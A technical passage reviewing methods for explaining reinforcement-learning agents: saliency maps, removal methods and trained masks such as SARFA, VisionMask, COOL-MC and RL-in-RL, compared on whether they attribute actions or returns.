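An action saliency map would be identical at the two junctions. The return gradient differs between them, but it understates how much the readings contribute to the return at the second. Setting x₁ to 0 there lowers π from 0.953 to 0.731 and the return by 2.2 points, more than twice the 0.90 estimated from the gradient. This is mild saturation again, because the curve is nearly flat at 0.953 and gets steeper as the vehicle becomes less certain.

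Integrated gradients of the return, with both readings at 0 as the baseline, add up to 4.5. The vehicle would lose this much return if it had neither reading, because π would fall to 0.5. The scores for removing one reading at a time add up to only 2.9, because each reading partly makes up for the loss of the other.

In practice, actions often have nearly equal values. After training an agent on Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the best and second-best actions differed in value by about 0.04 on average, in states worth about 15. A pixel that made the agent switch between them would rank high on an action map, but a single switch would lower the expected return by about 0.3%. These values are the critic's estimates, and some of the game's 18 actions may be much worse than the top two.

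If the feature is off by the same small amount at every step, as with a badly calibrated sensor, the formula applies at each step. The gradient of the return with respect to that error is the sum of the return gradients over the episode, discounted by γ per step and averaged over episodes. This follows from the policy gradient theorem, which describes how the return changes with any parameter of the policy, if the size of the error is treated as a parameter.

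Action attributions do give a one-sided guarantee about the return. Zhang and colleagues prove that altering an agent's observations can lower its value by at most a constant times the largest resulting change in its action probabilities. A feature that never affects the action therefore can't affect the return. But the constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is 19,802, while no two returns can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore useful only when the action probabilities change very little.

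### Three ways round the break

Computing the return gradient requires Q(s,a) for every action, but the agent tries only one action at a time. The known ways to estimate this gradient either sample the environment or replace it with something differentiable.

**Sampling: the score-function estimator.** Since ∂π = π × ∂log π, one can rewrite the return gradient as an average over the agent's own actions:

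∂J/∂xᵢ = average of G × ∂log π(a|x)/∂xᵢ

G is the return the agent earned after taking action a. To estimate the gradient, we let the agent act, record the return, and multiply it by a derivative computed from the policy network alone. Policy-gradient training uses the same estimator for the network's weights, and Yang and colleagues use it to train a mask.

The estimate is correct on average, but individual samples can be far off. At the first junction, where the true answer is 0, the vehicle takes the usual turn in 95% of runs, and each of those runs gives x₁ a score of 0.76. The remaining 5% give −15.2. The standard deviation is 3.4, so it takes more than 1,100 runs from the same junction to reduce the standard error to 0.1. Estimates from real episodes vary even more, because traffic and later actions add noise to G.

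The usual way to reduce this noise is to subtract the expected return from G, which leaves the average unchanged because the action probabilities always add up to 1. At the first junction, this removes all the noise, because G is always 8 and every sample becomes 0. At the second junction, it raises the standard deviation from 0.22 to 3.8, because almost the whole estimate now comes from the rare wrong turns.

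The estimator also requires a simulator that can be reset to the same state many times, at least when attributing a single moment. It fails for agents such as DQN that always take the highest-scoring action, because their action probabilities are 0 or 1 and the gradient is zero except at the exact point where the choice flips. The agent can be made to choose at random in proportion to its scores, but the attributions then describe a slightly different agent.

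**Differentiating through a learned Q.** The critic can stand in for the environment as long as the true state stays fixed. For an agent whose steering is a function μ(x) of the observation, the gradient is

∂Q(s,a)/∂a × ∂μ(x)/∂xᵢ, with a = μ(x)

where only the action passes through x. With separate actions, one puts the critic's estimates of Q(s,a) into the sum and needs no sampling at all. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses this gradient to search for the observation error that does an agent the most harm, and finds one within 10 milliseconds. It keeps the true state in Q for a practical reason, that the critic may be unreliable on states it has never seen. For attribution the fixed state is essential, because without it the calculation turns back into a gradient of the forecast.

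However, every error in the critic becomes an error in the attribution. The attribution depends on the difference in value between actions, which critics estimate poorly. In Seaquest, a 0.3% error in one action's value would be enough to reverse the order of the top two actions and the sign of the scores. Where the true reward jumps, as it does near the parked lorry, the critic's estimate changes smoothly, and how steeply it changes depends on the critic's training rather than on the road. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent's own critic was a poor or impractical guide in many cases, and designed two attacks that don't use it.

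One can train a network to model the environment by predicting the next state and the reward, then apply the chain rule through the policy and the model together. This allows gradients over several steps, but small errors in the predicted states accumulate, and the attribution reflects the model's rules, which may differ from the environment's.

The gradients of a learned reward function can largely miss an input that the true reward depends on. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied an agent in a small grid that earned 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from the pictures before and after each move, and its predictions closely matched the true rewards. Computing the true reward requires finding the goal in the first picture, because the agent covers it in the second. But the network's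 gradients were almost entirely on the second picture.

The researchers therefore guessed that the network's prediction depended only on whether a goal was visible after the move. They tested this with handmade pictures. The network predicted about 1 when the goal was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing, and about 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one.

The group found a similar shortcut in Seaquest with a removal method that blurs parts of the screen. The reward model relied mainly on the score display, which changes the moment the agent earns a point. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the model relied on the ball instead. Attributing the agent's reward through the Seaquest model would trace the agent's actions to the digits on the screen and could miss the fish.

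A wrong reward model can still train a good agent. When Michaud and colleagues put two goals in the grid, the model's outputs changed completely, yet agents trained on them earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the real reward. In Seaquest, hiding the score display reduced the return of agents trained on the model's reward from 712 to 540. The return of agents trained on the true reward fell even more, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop can't be attributed simply to the model's reliance on the display. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps give equal weight to all changes in a reward model's output, although many of them don't affect what an agent learns to do.

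These maps also differentiate the predicted reward with respect to the state, just as a critic's gradient differentiates the critic's forecast. They show what the model rewards. To find which observations help the agent earn that reward, an analyst still has to hold the state fixed and trace their effect through the policy. Using the model as a substitute for the reward needs justification unless developers trained the agent on that learned reward, for instance one fitted to human preferences. In that case, the model's output is the reward the agent received, even if the model relies on shortcuts.

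All three estimates are slopes at the current observation, so even a perfect one would give 0.90 instead of 2.2 for the value of x₁ at the second junction. Anyone who can run the simulator can measure the 2.2 directly by removing the reading and letting the vehicle drive.

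## Removing parts of the input and measuring the change

Setting one of the vehicle's readings to 0 and letting it drive is an example of a removal method, or perturbation method. These methods all follow the same steps:

1. Pick a part of the observation, such as a patch of pixels or one sensor reading.
2. Blur it, grey it out or replace it with another value.
3. Run the agent's network on the altered observation.
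4. Record how far some quantity moves, and use this as the part's score.
5. Restore the part and repeat with the next one.

Removal methods need no derivatives, so they also work on programs that can't be differentiated, such as a chess engine. They differ mainly in what they record. Most published versions record only the network's output, so they explain the action or the forecast but not the return.

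### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the version that later methods usually compare themselves with. They avoided grey squares because a square adds edges and a colour of its own. A grey square might, for example, make an image classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. They used a local blur instead:

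Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a round mask whose values fall smoothly from near 1 at the chosen pixel to near 0 far away, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame, blurred only around the chosen pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong this way makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

Two scores record the effect, one for the policy and one for the critic:

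S(policy) = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

S(critic) = ½ (V − V′)²

Here uₐ is the network's score for action a before it converts the scores into probabilities, V is the critic's forecast, and the prime marks the values after blurring. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the 80 × 80 frame at every fifth pixel in each direction, so a map takes about 256 runs of the network. Beylier and colleagues still used this blur in 2025, but recorded the change in a hidden layer.

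Squaring the change discards its sign, so a smudge that lowers the forecast from 4 to 3 gets the same score, 0.5, as one that raises it from 4 to 5. The policy score can also be large when the policy hasn't changed. If a smudge adds 1 to the raw scores of all six actions, the policy score is 3, but the action probabilities stay the same.

The maps helped the researchers find out why some agents played MsPacman badly. The agents tracked the corridors and ignored the ghosts, which led the researchers to check the game's rewards. An agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it, so being caught carried no direct penalty.

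Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether the saliency maps could reveal when an agent relies on the wrong cue. They trained pairs of agents to copy a strong player in three games. For one agent in each pair, a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen encoded the strong player's most likely move, while the control agent saw random values there. All the agents matched or exceeded human scores, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps of the two kinds differed clearly in all three games.

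They then showed 31 students videos of the two Breakout agents, first without maps and then with them. Before seeing the maps, 11 students said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and afterwards 18 did. Some of this improvement could come from watching the agents a second time. With the maps, 21 students said that the other agent relied mainly on the hint pixels.

The hint pixels gave the researchers a known correct answer about what drives the agent's actions, but not about how many points depended on the hints. To measure that, they would have to scramble the hints and let the agent keep playing.

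### Isolating the effect on one action

These maps highlight a feature if smudging it affects every action, even if the feature has nothing to do with the action taken. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move more attractive.

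Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), starts from the Q-values of all actions before and after the removal. Let s be the original input, s′ the altered one and â the action the agent chose. The specificity term measures how far â loses ground to the other actions:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

The relevance term checks whether the removal also rearranges the other actions. It applies the same exponential formula to every action except â, which gives the shares R(s,a), and compares the shares before and after:

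D = Σ R(s′,a) × log[R(s′,a) / R(s,a)], summed over a ≠ â

K = 1/(1 + D)

K is 1 when the other actions keep their shares and approaches 0 as they change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the driving agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and its values for swerving, going straight and braking are 2, 1 and 0. It therefore swerves. The table shows three features that change these invented values in different ways:

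| Effect of removing the feature | New Q-values | Δp | K | SARFA score | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers all three values | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers only swerving | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Raises only braking | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the original Q-values are correct and that the agent lacks the feature for one step. The road stays the same, so the agent's return is the original Q-value of its new action. Without the second feature, the agent goes straight and its return is 1 instead of 2. Without the third, it brakes, and its return is 0 instead of the predicted 3.

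SARFA correctly gives no importance to the first feature, which a map of the critic's forecast would highlight. But it ranks the second feature above the third, although losing the third reduces expected reward by twice as much. This happens because SARFA estimates expected reward only from the critic's Q-values for the altered input. Those Q-values are forecasts for a situation that doesn't exist, and SARFA doesn't measure what the agent would earn in the real situation.

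The score also depends on the units of reward. Dividing all the rewards by 10 leaves the agent's choices unchanged but reduces the second feature's score from 0.62 to 0.09, because it brings the exponentials closer together.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on the chess engine Stockfish, which searches ahead and evaluates positions with hand-made rules. They gave 40 club-level players 15 puzzles. The players solved 72% with SARFA maps, 57% without a map, 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with maps made by an earlier method that records only the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. Players therefore did worse with either of the other two kinds of map than with no map. A map of the pieces behind the engine's winning move gives away part of the solution, so the study measured how well a map works as a hint.

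In a second chess test, three stronger players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the others with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. This is evidence of plausibility, because the test compares the maps with human judgement.

The evidence for Go and three Atari games consists of example pictures. In one Go position, SARFA highlighted a group of four white stones and the black stones around it, while the older blur-style scoring highlighted almost every stone on the board. SARFA's Atari maps also looked more focused. However, the Atari agents output action probabilities and a single state value, not Q-values, and Puri and colleagues don't explain what they used instead.

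One way to check such scores is to test whether they predict the agent's actions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assign each feature to the action it supports most, then hold a vote in which features close to the agent count for more. They tested this on a simple Pac-Man whose input lists every object's position. When the scores came from plain removal, a vote among the pieces of food matched the agent's move in 68% of states. SARFA reached 65%, and gradient methods reached 27–29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. No method exceeded 46% in the games with picture input.

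Chen and colleagues also noticed that SARFA pointed to the wrong directions when little food was left, and suspect that K then dominated the score. Their test concerns only actions, so even a perfect result would not show which food earned the agent its points.

### Training a network to draw the mask

Scoring patches one at a time doesn't show which patches together are enough to produce the action. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, published at the IJCAI conference in 2025, instead train a network to draw a mask for the whole frame. Their method, VisionMask, produces one mask for every action the agent could take. It keeps the visible part of the frame and fills the rest with a reference value r:

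masked frame = s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

The agent's own weights stay fixed. Training relies on two contrasts:

- **Between actions.** The mask for the chosen action should lead the agent to choose it, while the masks for the other actions should lead the agent away from it.
- **Between features.** When the agent sees only what the mask hides, it should have no preference, so its action probabilities should be equal.

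A further penalty keeps the masks small, since a mask that shows everything would satisfy both contrasts.

Zuo and colleagues trained the masks on recorded frames from six games and simulators, using roughly 8,000 to 16,000 frames from each. The table gives the percentage of test frames on which the agent takes its original action when it sees only the masked frame. "Explainer" is an older trained mask designed for image classifiers.

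| Method | Super Mario Bros | Enduro | Seaquest | MsPacman | VizDoom | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 76.1 | 97.6 |
| Blurred patches | 16.9 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 92.7 |

VisionMask leads the blur and SARFA by a wide margin partly because its training optimises almost exactly what the table measures. The comparison with Explainer is fairer, and VisionMask's gains there range from 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. In a separate study, over 89% of 63 participants found VisionMask's maps helpful, but they saw no other method's maps.

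Researchers can also use the masks to find useful experiments. In one Super Mario frame, the mask marked a piranha plant, and Mario was moving left. With the plant deleted, the agent chose to jump right.

VisionMask is still a form of action matching. At 95.9% agreement, the actions differ in about 41 of every 1,000 steps, and the figure doesn't show whether those differences were harmless or sent Mario into a pit. Zuo and colleagues leave future rewards to later work.

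### Recording what happens to the patient

A removal method can explain the return if it records the outcome instead of the network's output. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this with simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator, a benchmark built from about 17,000 intensive-care records, has 716 patient conditions. At each step, the agent sees 47 measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and picks one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the expected undiscounted return equals the probability of survival.

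COOL-MC is a program that combines trained agents with a model checker, which is software that computes the probability of an event in a system with known rules. To score one measurement, it:

1. sets all the weights that lead from this measurement into the network to zero
2. asks the altered policy for an action in every patient condition it can reach
3. looks up the probabilities of what happens next after each action
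4. computes the new probability of survival and compares it with the old one.

The patient's true condition still determines what happens next, as a return attribution requires. The agent lacks the measurement for the whole treatment.

Once the policy is fixed, each condition leads to others with known probabilities. The chance of survival p(s) from condition s is therefore an average over the next conditions:

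p(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × p(s′), summed over s′

where a is the action the policy takes in s, T is the probability of moving from s to s′, and p is 1 for survival and 0 for death. This gives one linear equation per condition, and the model checker solves them all together.

Gross illustrates the model format with a toy example of a patient. The first treatment leads to immediate survival with probability 0.3 and to a second condition, which 80% of patients survive, with probability 0.7, so the probability of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The alternative treatment leads to the second condition with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so the probability of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If cutting a measurement makes the policy switch from the first treatment to the alternative, that measurement's score is 0.86 − 0.32 = 0.54.

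The result is exact because the calculation covers every possible course of treatment, weighted by its probability. Estimating a survival rate near 0.875 with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 109,000 simulated patients for each measurement.

The intact policy achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the best possible in this model. The worst possible policy achieves 0.633, so no removal can lower survival by more than 0.242. The largest drop came from removing the total fluid given in the previous four hours from the policy's input. As a cross-check, Gross shuffled each measurement's values among the conditions and looked for changes in the agent's action. The fluid total ranked first in 93.4% of conditions. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the previous dose and takes too little account of how the patient is doing. This problem could not be seen from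 the survival probability alone, which was already the best possible.

An exact calculation requires the probabilities of every transition, a limited set of actions, a policy that depends only on the current observation, and few enough reachable states to fit in memory. Following a single policy helps keep the number of reachable states small. In *COOL-MC* (2026), which applied the same program to a blood bank's platelet orders, the trained policy could reach only 5,209 of 1,684,220 states within the period examined. Removing the agent's information about the freshest stock raised the risk of running out more than removing any other information did.

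The answer is exact only for the sepsis model, whose probabilities come from treatment records from 2001 to 2012, and Gross warns against drawing medical conclusions from it. Atari games and driving simulators don't come with a table of transition probabilities, but one can still remove the feature and estimate the effect by averaging the return over many episodes.

### When the altered input confuses the agent

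An altered frame is usually unlike any the agent saw in training. The agent may behave differently because it has lost information or because the frame is unfamiliar, and a removal score combines the two effects.

The confusion can be large. For the vehicle at the second junction, setting the first reading to 0 reduces the return by 2.2 points. Setting it to −3, a value that never occurred in training, lowers the probability of the usual turn to 0.007 and reduces the return by 9.5 points. Losing both readings and having to guess reduces it by only 4.5, so most of the 9.5 comes from misleading the vehicle.

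The replacement value also affected the results in experiments with VisionMask. In Super Mario Bros, Zuo and colleagues changed only what fills the hidden areas. One test reveals the marked pixels first and tracks how quickly the original action becomes likely again. VisionMask scored 67.5 on this test with the game's background colour and 51.7 with black, a difference almost as large as the gap between VisionMask and Explainer in that game. On the opposite test, which deletes the marked pixels first, black did better than the background colour.

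Setting weights to zero has the same problem, because it is equivalent to feeding the network a constant 0. If the sepsis measurements reach the network in their original units, a fluid total of 0 means that the patient has had no fluids for four hours, and a blood pressure of 0 is even less realistic. A policy that receives this false fluid total may give too much fluid, so some of the lost survival could come from false information.

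More natural replacements reduce the confusion. Shuffling keeps each value realistic, although it can combine one patient's blood pressure with another's lactate level. A study of bridge maintenance, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), rounds a feature to a few coarse levels instead of removing it. This is milder but leaves some of the information in place. Some objects have no realistic replacement. Puri and colleagues never remove the king in chess, because the resulting position would be illegal, and note that removing the paddle from Pong also creates an invalid state. Saulières reports a recommendation to choose the kind of alteration that suits the task before making any saliency maps. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five of these methods on four games.

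Retraining the agent without the feature removes most of the confusion. But as with the Pong agent and the enemy paddle, retraining shows whether an agent can do without the feature, not how much the original agent relied on it.

If an operator wants to know which sensor failure would reduce the return most, the measured change should include the mistakes the agent makes because the replacement input is unfamiliar. The right replacement is what the broken sensor would output, whether that is 0, the last good reading or noise.

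### When two features carry the same information

Even a perfect replacement gives misleading scores when features overlap. Suppose the vehicle has two cameras pointed at the same sign. It earns 9 if it can read the sign and 4 on average if it has to guess:

| Working cameras | Return if one camera is enough | Return if it needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 9 |
| First only | 9 | 4 |
| Second only | 9 | 4 |
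| Neither | 4 | 4 |

If either camera is enough on its own, removing just one loses no points, so both score 0 even though the sign is worth 5 points. If the vehicle needs both cameras, removing either one loses all 5 points, so each scores 5 and the scores add up to 10.

A score of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent ignores a feature. Gross and Spieker (2024) introduced the method of cutting inputs and recomputing outcomes in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In one of their tests, cutting the input for an agent's horizontal position lowered its chance of avoiding collisions from 0.68 to 0.25, which is good evidence that the agent needs it. In another, a taxi agent was still certain to complete two jobs after losing the passenger's horizontal position. Gross and Spieker infer from unchanged results like this that the feature has no influence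 on the outcome. That inference is too quick, because the taxi agent might have got the same information from another input. The platelet study is more careful and treats a negligible change as a sign of redundancy.

The same caution applies to the sepsis policy. The previous dose is correlated with the patient's condition, and many of the 47 measurements describe overlapping aspects of that condition. Removing one measurement may have little effect, even if the policy relies heavily on the group, because the others supply similar information. The large drop when the fluid total is removed shows that the policy uses it, but testing whether the policy neglects the patient's condition would require removing all the related measurements together.

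An agent's memory can also duplicate what is on the screen. In Pong, the maps made by Greydanus and colleagues showed an agent attending to little besides its own paddle just before a winning shot, "not even the ball". They explain that the agent hardly needs to watch the ball because its path is predictable. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* lists this among the claims that researchers based on saliency maps without testing them experimentally. The blur affected only the latest frame, while the agent's memory still held information from earlier frames, so the map can't show whether the ball matters. Blurring the ball in every frame and counting the points would show whether it does.

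VisionMask's contrast between features gives some protection against missing one of two duplicate cues. If the mask shows only one, the agent can still recognise the right action from the hidden one, and training penalises this. However, the penalty on the mask's size discourages including both.

Removing features one at a time can miss information that several of them share, and the direct remedy is to remove them in groups. The sepsis policy's 47 measurements form 1,081 pairs, which a model checker could work through, but testing only pairs would miss information that three measurements share. There are about 141 trillion possible groups of any size, and Shapley values deal with redundancy by averaging a feature's effect over all of them.

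## Training a mask that keeps the reward the same

Testing 141 trillion groups of measurements one at a time is infeasible, but a network can learn which group to leave visible. VisionMask trains such a network to keep the agent's actions the same. A network that keeps the rewards the same must also learn without a derivative of the reward with respect to the action. Yang and colleagues' method, RL-in-RL, does this by treating the search for a good mask as a separate reinforcement learning problem. It builds on an action-matching method from the same university department.

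### The action-matching predecessor

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network called SSINet to draw a mask for every frame an agent sees. The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and multiplies the frame x, so hidden pixels turn black. The agent should act on the masked frame as it would on the full one, and the mask should show as little as possible. The loss for one frame combines these two aims:

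L = ½[π(m ⊙ x) − π(x)]² + α‖m‖₁

Here π is the agent's frozen policy, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and α sets the price of a visible pixel.

SSINet has an encoder that compresses the frame into small feature maps and a decoder that expands them into a full-size mask. The encoder is the agent's feature extractor with its weights frozen, so only the decoder learns. This speeds up training and reduces overfitting. The training data were 50,000 recorded frames with the actions the agent took, so training needs no simulator after the recording.

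Using black as the fill colour caused a problem in the game Tennis, where the important objects are black. Multiplying a black pixel by 0 or by 1 gives the same result, so the mask had no effect on these objects. Shi and colleagues avoided this by adding a small value to every pixel before masking.

They also tested SSINet in Duckietown, a simulator of small self-driving cars. The agent learned to drive on one map and then drove on ten, with and without the mask. On nine of the ten maps, it earned more with the masked view than with the full one, so matching actions closely on recorded frames didn't keep the return the same. Presumably the mask hid scenery that distracted the agent on unfamiliar roads. Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks keep what the task requires and filter out the rest. But the higher return is a reason to doubt the mask as an explanation of the agent, because a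 mask that reproduced the agent's behaviour would also reproduce its failures.

### Replacing the action with the reward

Yang and colleagues kept this encoder and decoder but changed what the mask has to preserve. Let s be the true state and R(s,a) the reward for taking action a there. The mask earns

r̃ = −[R(s, π(x)) − R(s, π(m ⊙ x))]²

which is 0 when the masked view leads to the same reward as the full view, and negative otherwise. Both terms use the true state s, as an attribution of reward requires.

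The invented example of the car that has to steer by at least 0.10 to clear a parked lorry shows how the two targets lead to different masks. The last two columns add a penalty of α = 0.001 times the visible share of the frame:

| Visible part of the frame | Share of frame | Steering | Reward | Action-matching loss | Reward-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0.12 | 2 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
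| Lorry and lane markings | 20% | 0.12 | 2 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| Lorry only | 8% | 0.15 | 2 | 0.00053 | 0.00008 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0.00 | −10 | 0.00720 | 144 |

The car needs the lane markings to steer by exactly 0.12, so a mask trained to keep the action the same keeps them. A mask trained to keep the reward the same drops them, because steering by 0.15 avoids the lorry just as well.

SSINet's decoder can learn by ordinary gradient descent, since its loss contains only networks. The new loss contains R, which has no usable derivative, so the decoder has to learn by trial and error:

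1. Put the simulator in a state s and take the frame x.
2. Run the frozen policy on x and record the reward for its action.
3. Let the mask network draw m, and run the same frozen policy on m ⊙ x.
4. Record the reward for this second action, taken from the same state s.
5. Score the mask with r̃ and reset the simulator.
6. After a batch of such trials, update the decoder to make high scores more likely.

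The update uses PPO, a common training algorithm that limits how far the policy can move at each step. It relies on the score-function estimator, so it needs the rewards but not their derivatives. The full objective is

J = average of r̃ − α‖m‖₁

The second term again keeps the mask small. The agent's critic needs a new last layer because it must predict r̃ instead of the game's reward.

Each episode lasts a single step because the two rewards are comparable only if both actions start from the same state. If one car steers by 0.15 and another by 0.12, they receive slightly different pictures on the next step, and their drives diverge from then on.

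### How much the agents earn behind the mask

Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of mask by the average return of an agent that sees only the masked frames. The method of Greydanus and colleagues supplied the blurred patches:

| Game | Reward matching (RL-in-RL) | Action matching (SSINet) | Blurred patches | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
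| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The two trained masks perform similarly. Reward matching is 1.7% better than action matching in Enduro, 8.7% better in Seaquest and 0.3% worse in Space Invaders. These figures are averages over five random seeds with no measure of spread, so even the difference in Seaquest could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues call the two methods comparable and write that they didn't set out to beat action matching.

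The table also has no column for the same agents with an unmasked view, so readers can't tell how much of the return each mask preserved, even though a reward-matching method is meant to preserve it.

Another problem with the comparison is that the figures for action matching, blurred patches and gradients are identical, to two decimal places, to those Shi and colleagues published in 2020. In that experiment, the agents learned to play while seeing only the marked pixels. Like any retraining test, this doesn't show whether the original agent relied on those pixels. Yang and colleagues describe their measure only as the return of a policy that takes masked states as inputs, so their own column could come from either a frozen agent or a retrained one.

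When a predictor is retrained on masked inputs, a mask can also score well because its shape encodes the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that train a selector, which chooses the visible features, together with a predictor, which predicts the answer from them. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single visible pixel. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit from the whole picture and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it left visible.

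Jethani and colleagues prove that one visible feature is enough for this trick whenever the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers. An Atari frame has 7,056 pixels and a game has at most 18 actions, so there are more than enough pixels to encode the action. SSINet and RL-in-RL train their masks with a frozen agent, which protects them during training because the agent can't learn a new code. An agent that learns to play from masked frames, however, could learn to use the outline of the visible region as well as what is inside it.

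### The lane markings in Duckietown

Duckietown is a better test of reward matching than the Atari games because it gives a reward at every step. The car gets more reward for driving fast and for keeping to the right side of the lane, and a penalty for approaching obstacles or leaving the road. In sample frames, the masked view led to the same reward as the full view, although the actions differed.

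The road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. Action matching marked all three. Reward matching marked only the right white line, or the left one when the right was out of sight. Yang and colleagues find this plausible because the lane always has the same width, so the position of the right line determines the positions of the other two.

They then removed the lines from the road itself, one kind at a time, and let the original agent drive with 100 random seeds. Its return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line, and fell sharply without the right white line. This test is the most convincing evidence for RL-in-RL, because it measures the return directly and doesn't depend on any mask. It also contradicts the human judgement in the earlier study, where Shi and colleagues marked the "true" features by hand to evaluate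 SSINet and chose the right white line and the yellow line.

Next, Yang and colleagues checked whether the extra marking came from the goal of matching actions or from the way SSINet learns. They trained their own network with PPO as before, but replaced the reward with

r̃ = −[π(x) − π(m ⊙ x)]²

which scores the mask on actions. The yellow line reappeared in the mask. Since the network and the training algorithm were the same as in RL-in-RL, the goal of matching actions must have been responsible. The evidence consists of example pictures, but the difference they show is clear-cut.

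A different choice of α could produce a similar effect. In the lorry example, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 makes action matching drop the lane markings too, because showing them would add a penalty of 0.0012 and reduce the error by only 0.00045. Yang and colleagues ran both methods with several values of α and found that the difference between the masks persisted.

Their explanation is that the yellow line helps the agent locate itself precisely, which it needs to do to repeat an action exactly. To test this, they compared the agent's actions with the full and the masked view over 500 steps. Compared with the normal road, the two sets of actions differed more when they removed the yellow line and less when they added two more.

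An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the yellow line affects the agent's actions, so a mask that explains actions should include it. They call marking the line redundant and even "fake", but it is redundant only for the return.

They also trained an agent on a road without a yellow line, and action matching still marked the line for this agent. They take this as further proof that action matching marks irrelevant features, since the agent can't have learned to use a line it never saw. But the agent can't have learned to ignore the line either, and a network that has learned to follow white lines may well react to a yellow one. If it does, the mask is again correct. Adding the yellow line to a frame and checking whether the steering changes would show whether the agent reacts to it.

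Yang and colleagues grant that action matching has the advantage of finding features that help people predict what the agent will do. They compare the features found by reward matching to a "safety boundary", meaning the elements that guarantee the expected performance, and hope that the two approaches can complement each other. They didn't test either claim with users, but the division makes sense for the car. The yellow line is useful to a passenger who wants to anticipate the next turn of the wheel, and the right white line is useful to an engineer deciding which road markings to repaint first.

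### When almost every reward is zero

One-step matching has a serious weakness in games that seldom pay a reward. Yang and colleagues counted the steps with a non-zero reward in three Atari games:

| Game | Steps per episode | Steps with a reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1,634 | 22 | 1.36% |
| Space Invaders | 921 | 33 | 3.59% |
| Breakout | 1,357 | 59 | 4.37% |

On more than 98% of steps in Pong, the original action earns 0. The masked action almost always earns 0 too, whatever the mask hides, so r̃ is 0 and only the penalty on visible pixels trains the mask. The few steps with a reward hardly help, because a point in Pong arrives when the ball leaves the screen, and by then the agent's current move can't change the result. The moves that decided the point came earlier, on steps where one-step matching compared 0 with 0.

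By this reasoning, the best mask for Pong is almost completely black. Yang and colleagues still present the three games as evidence that RL-in-RL can deal with rare rewards, since it produced sensible maps for them. In Breakout, the mask highlights the ball and the player's board, which they explain by saying that catching the ball directly determines the reward. But the player scores only when the ball has travelled back up and hit a brick, so at the moment of the catch there is no reward for one-step matching to preserve.

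Something other than the reward may therefore have shaped these maps, such as the frozen encoder, which already responds to the objects the agent learned to recognise. Training may also have stopped before the penalty had hidden everything. The masked agent earned 738 in Space Invaders, which shows that the mask kept useful features, but not that reward matching selected them. Training a mask without the reward term would provide a comparison, but the published ablations vary only α and a second setting, β, which zeroes faint mask values and mainly speeds up training.

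### Matching the return over several steps

Yang and colleagues offer a version for longer horizons, which compares discounted sums of K rewards instead of single rewards:

r̃ = −[(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K) − (r̃₁ + γr̃₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r̃_K)]²

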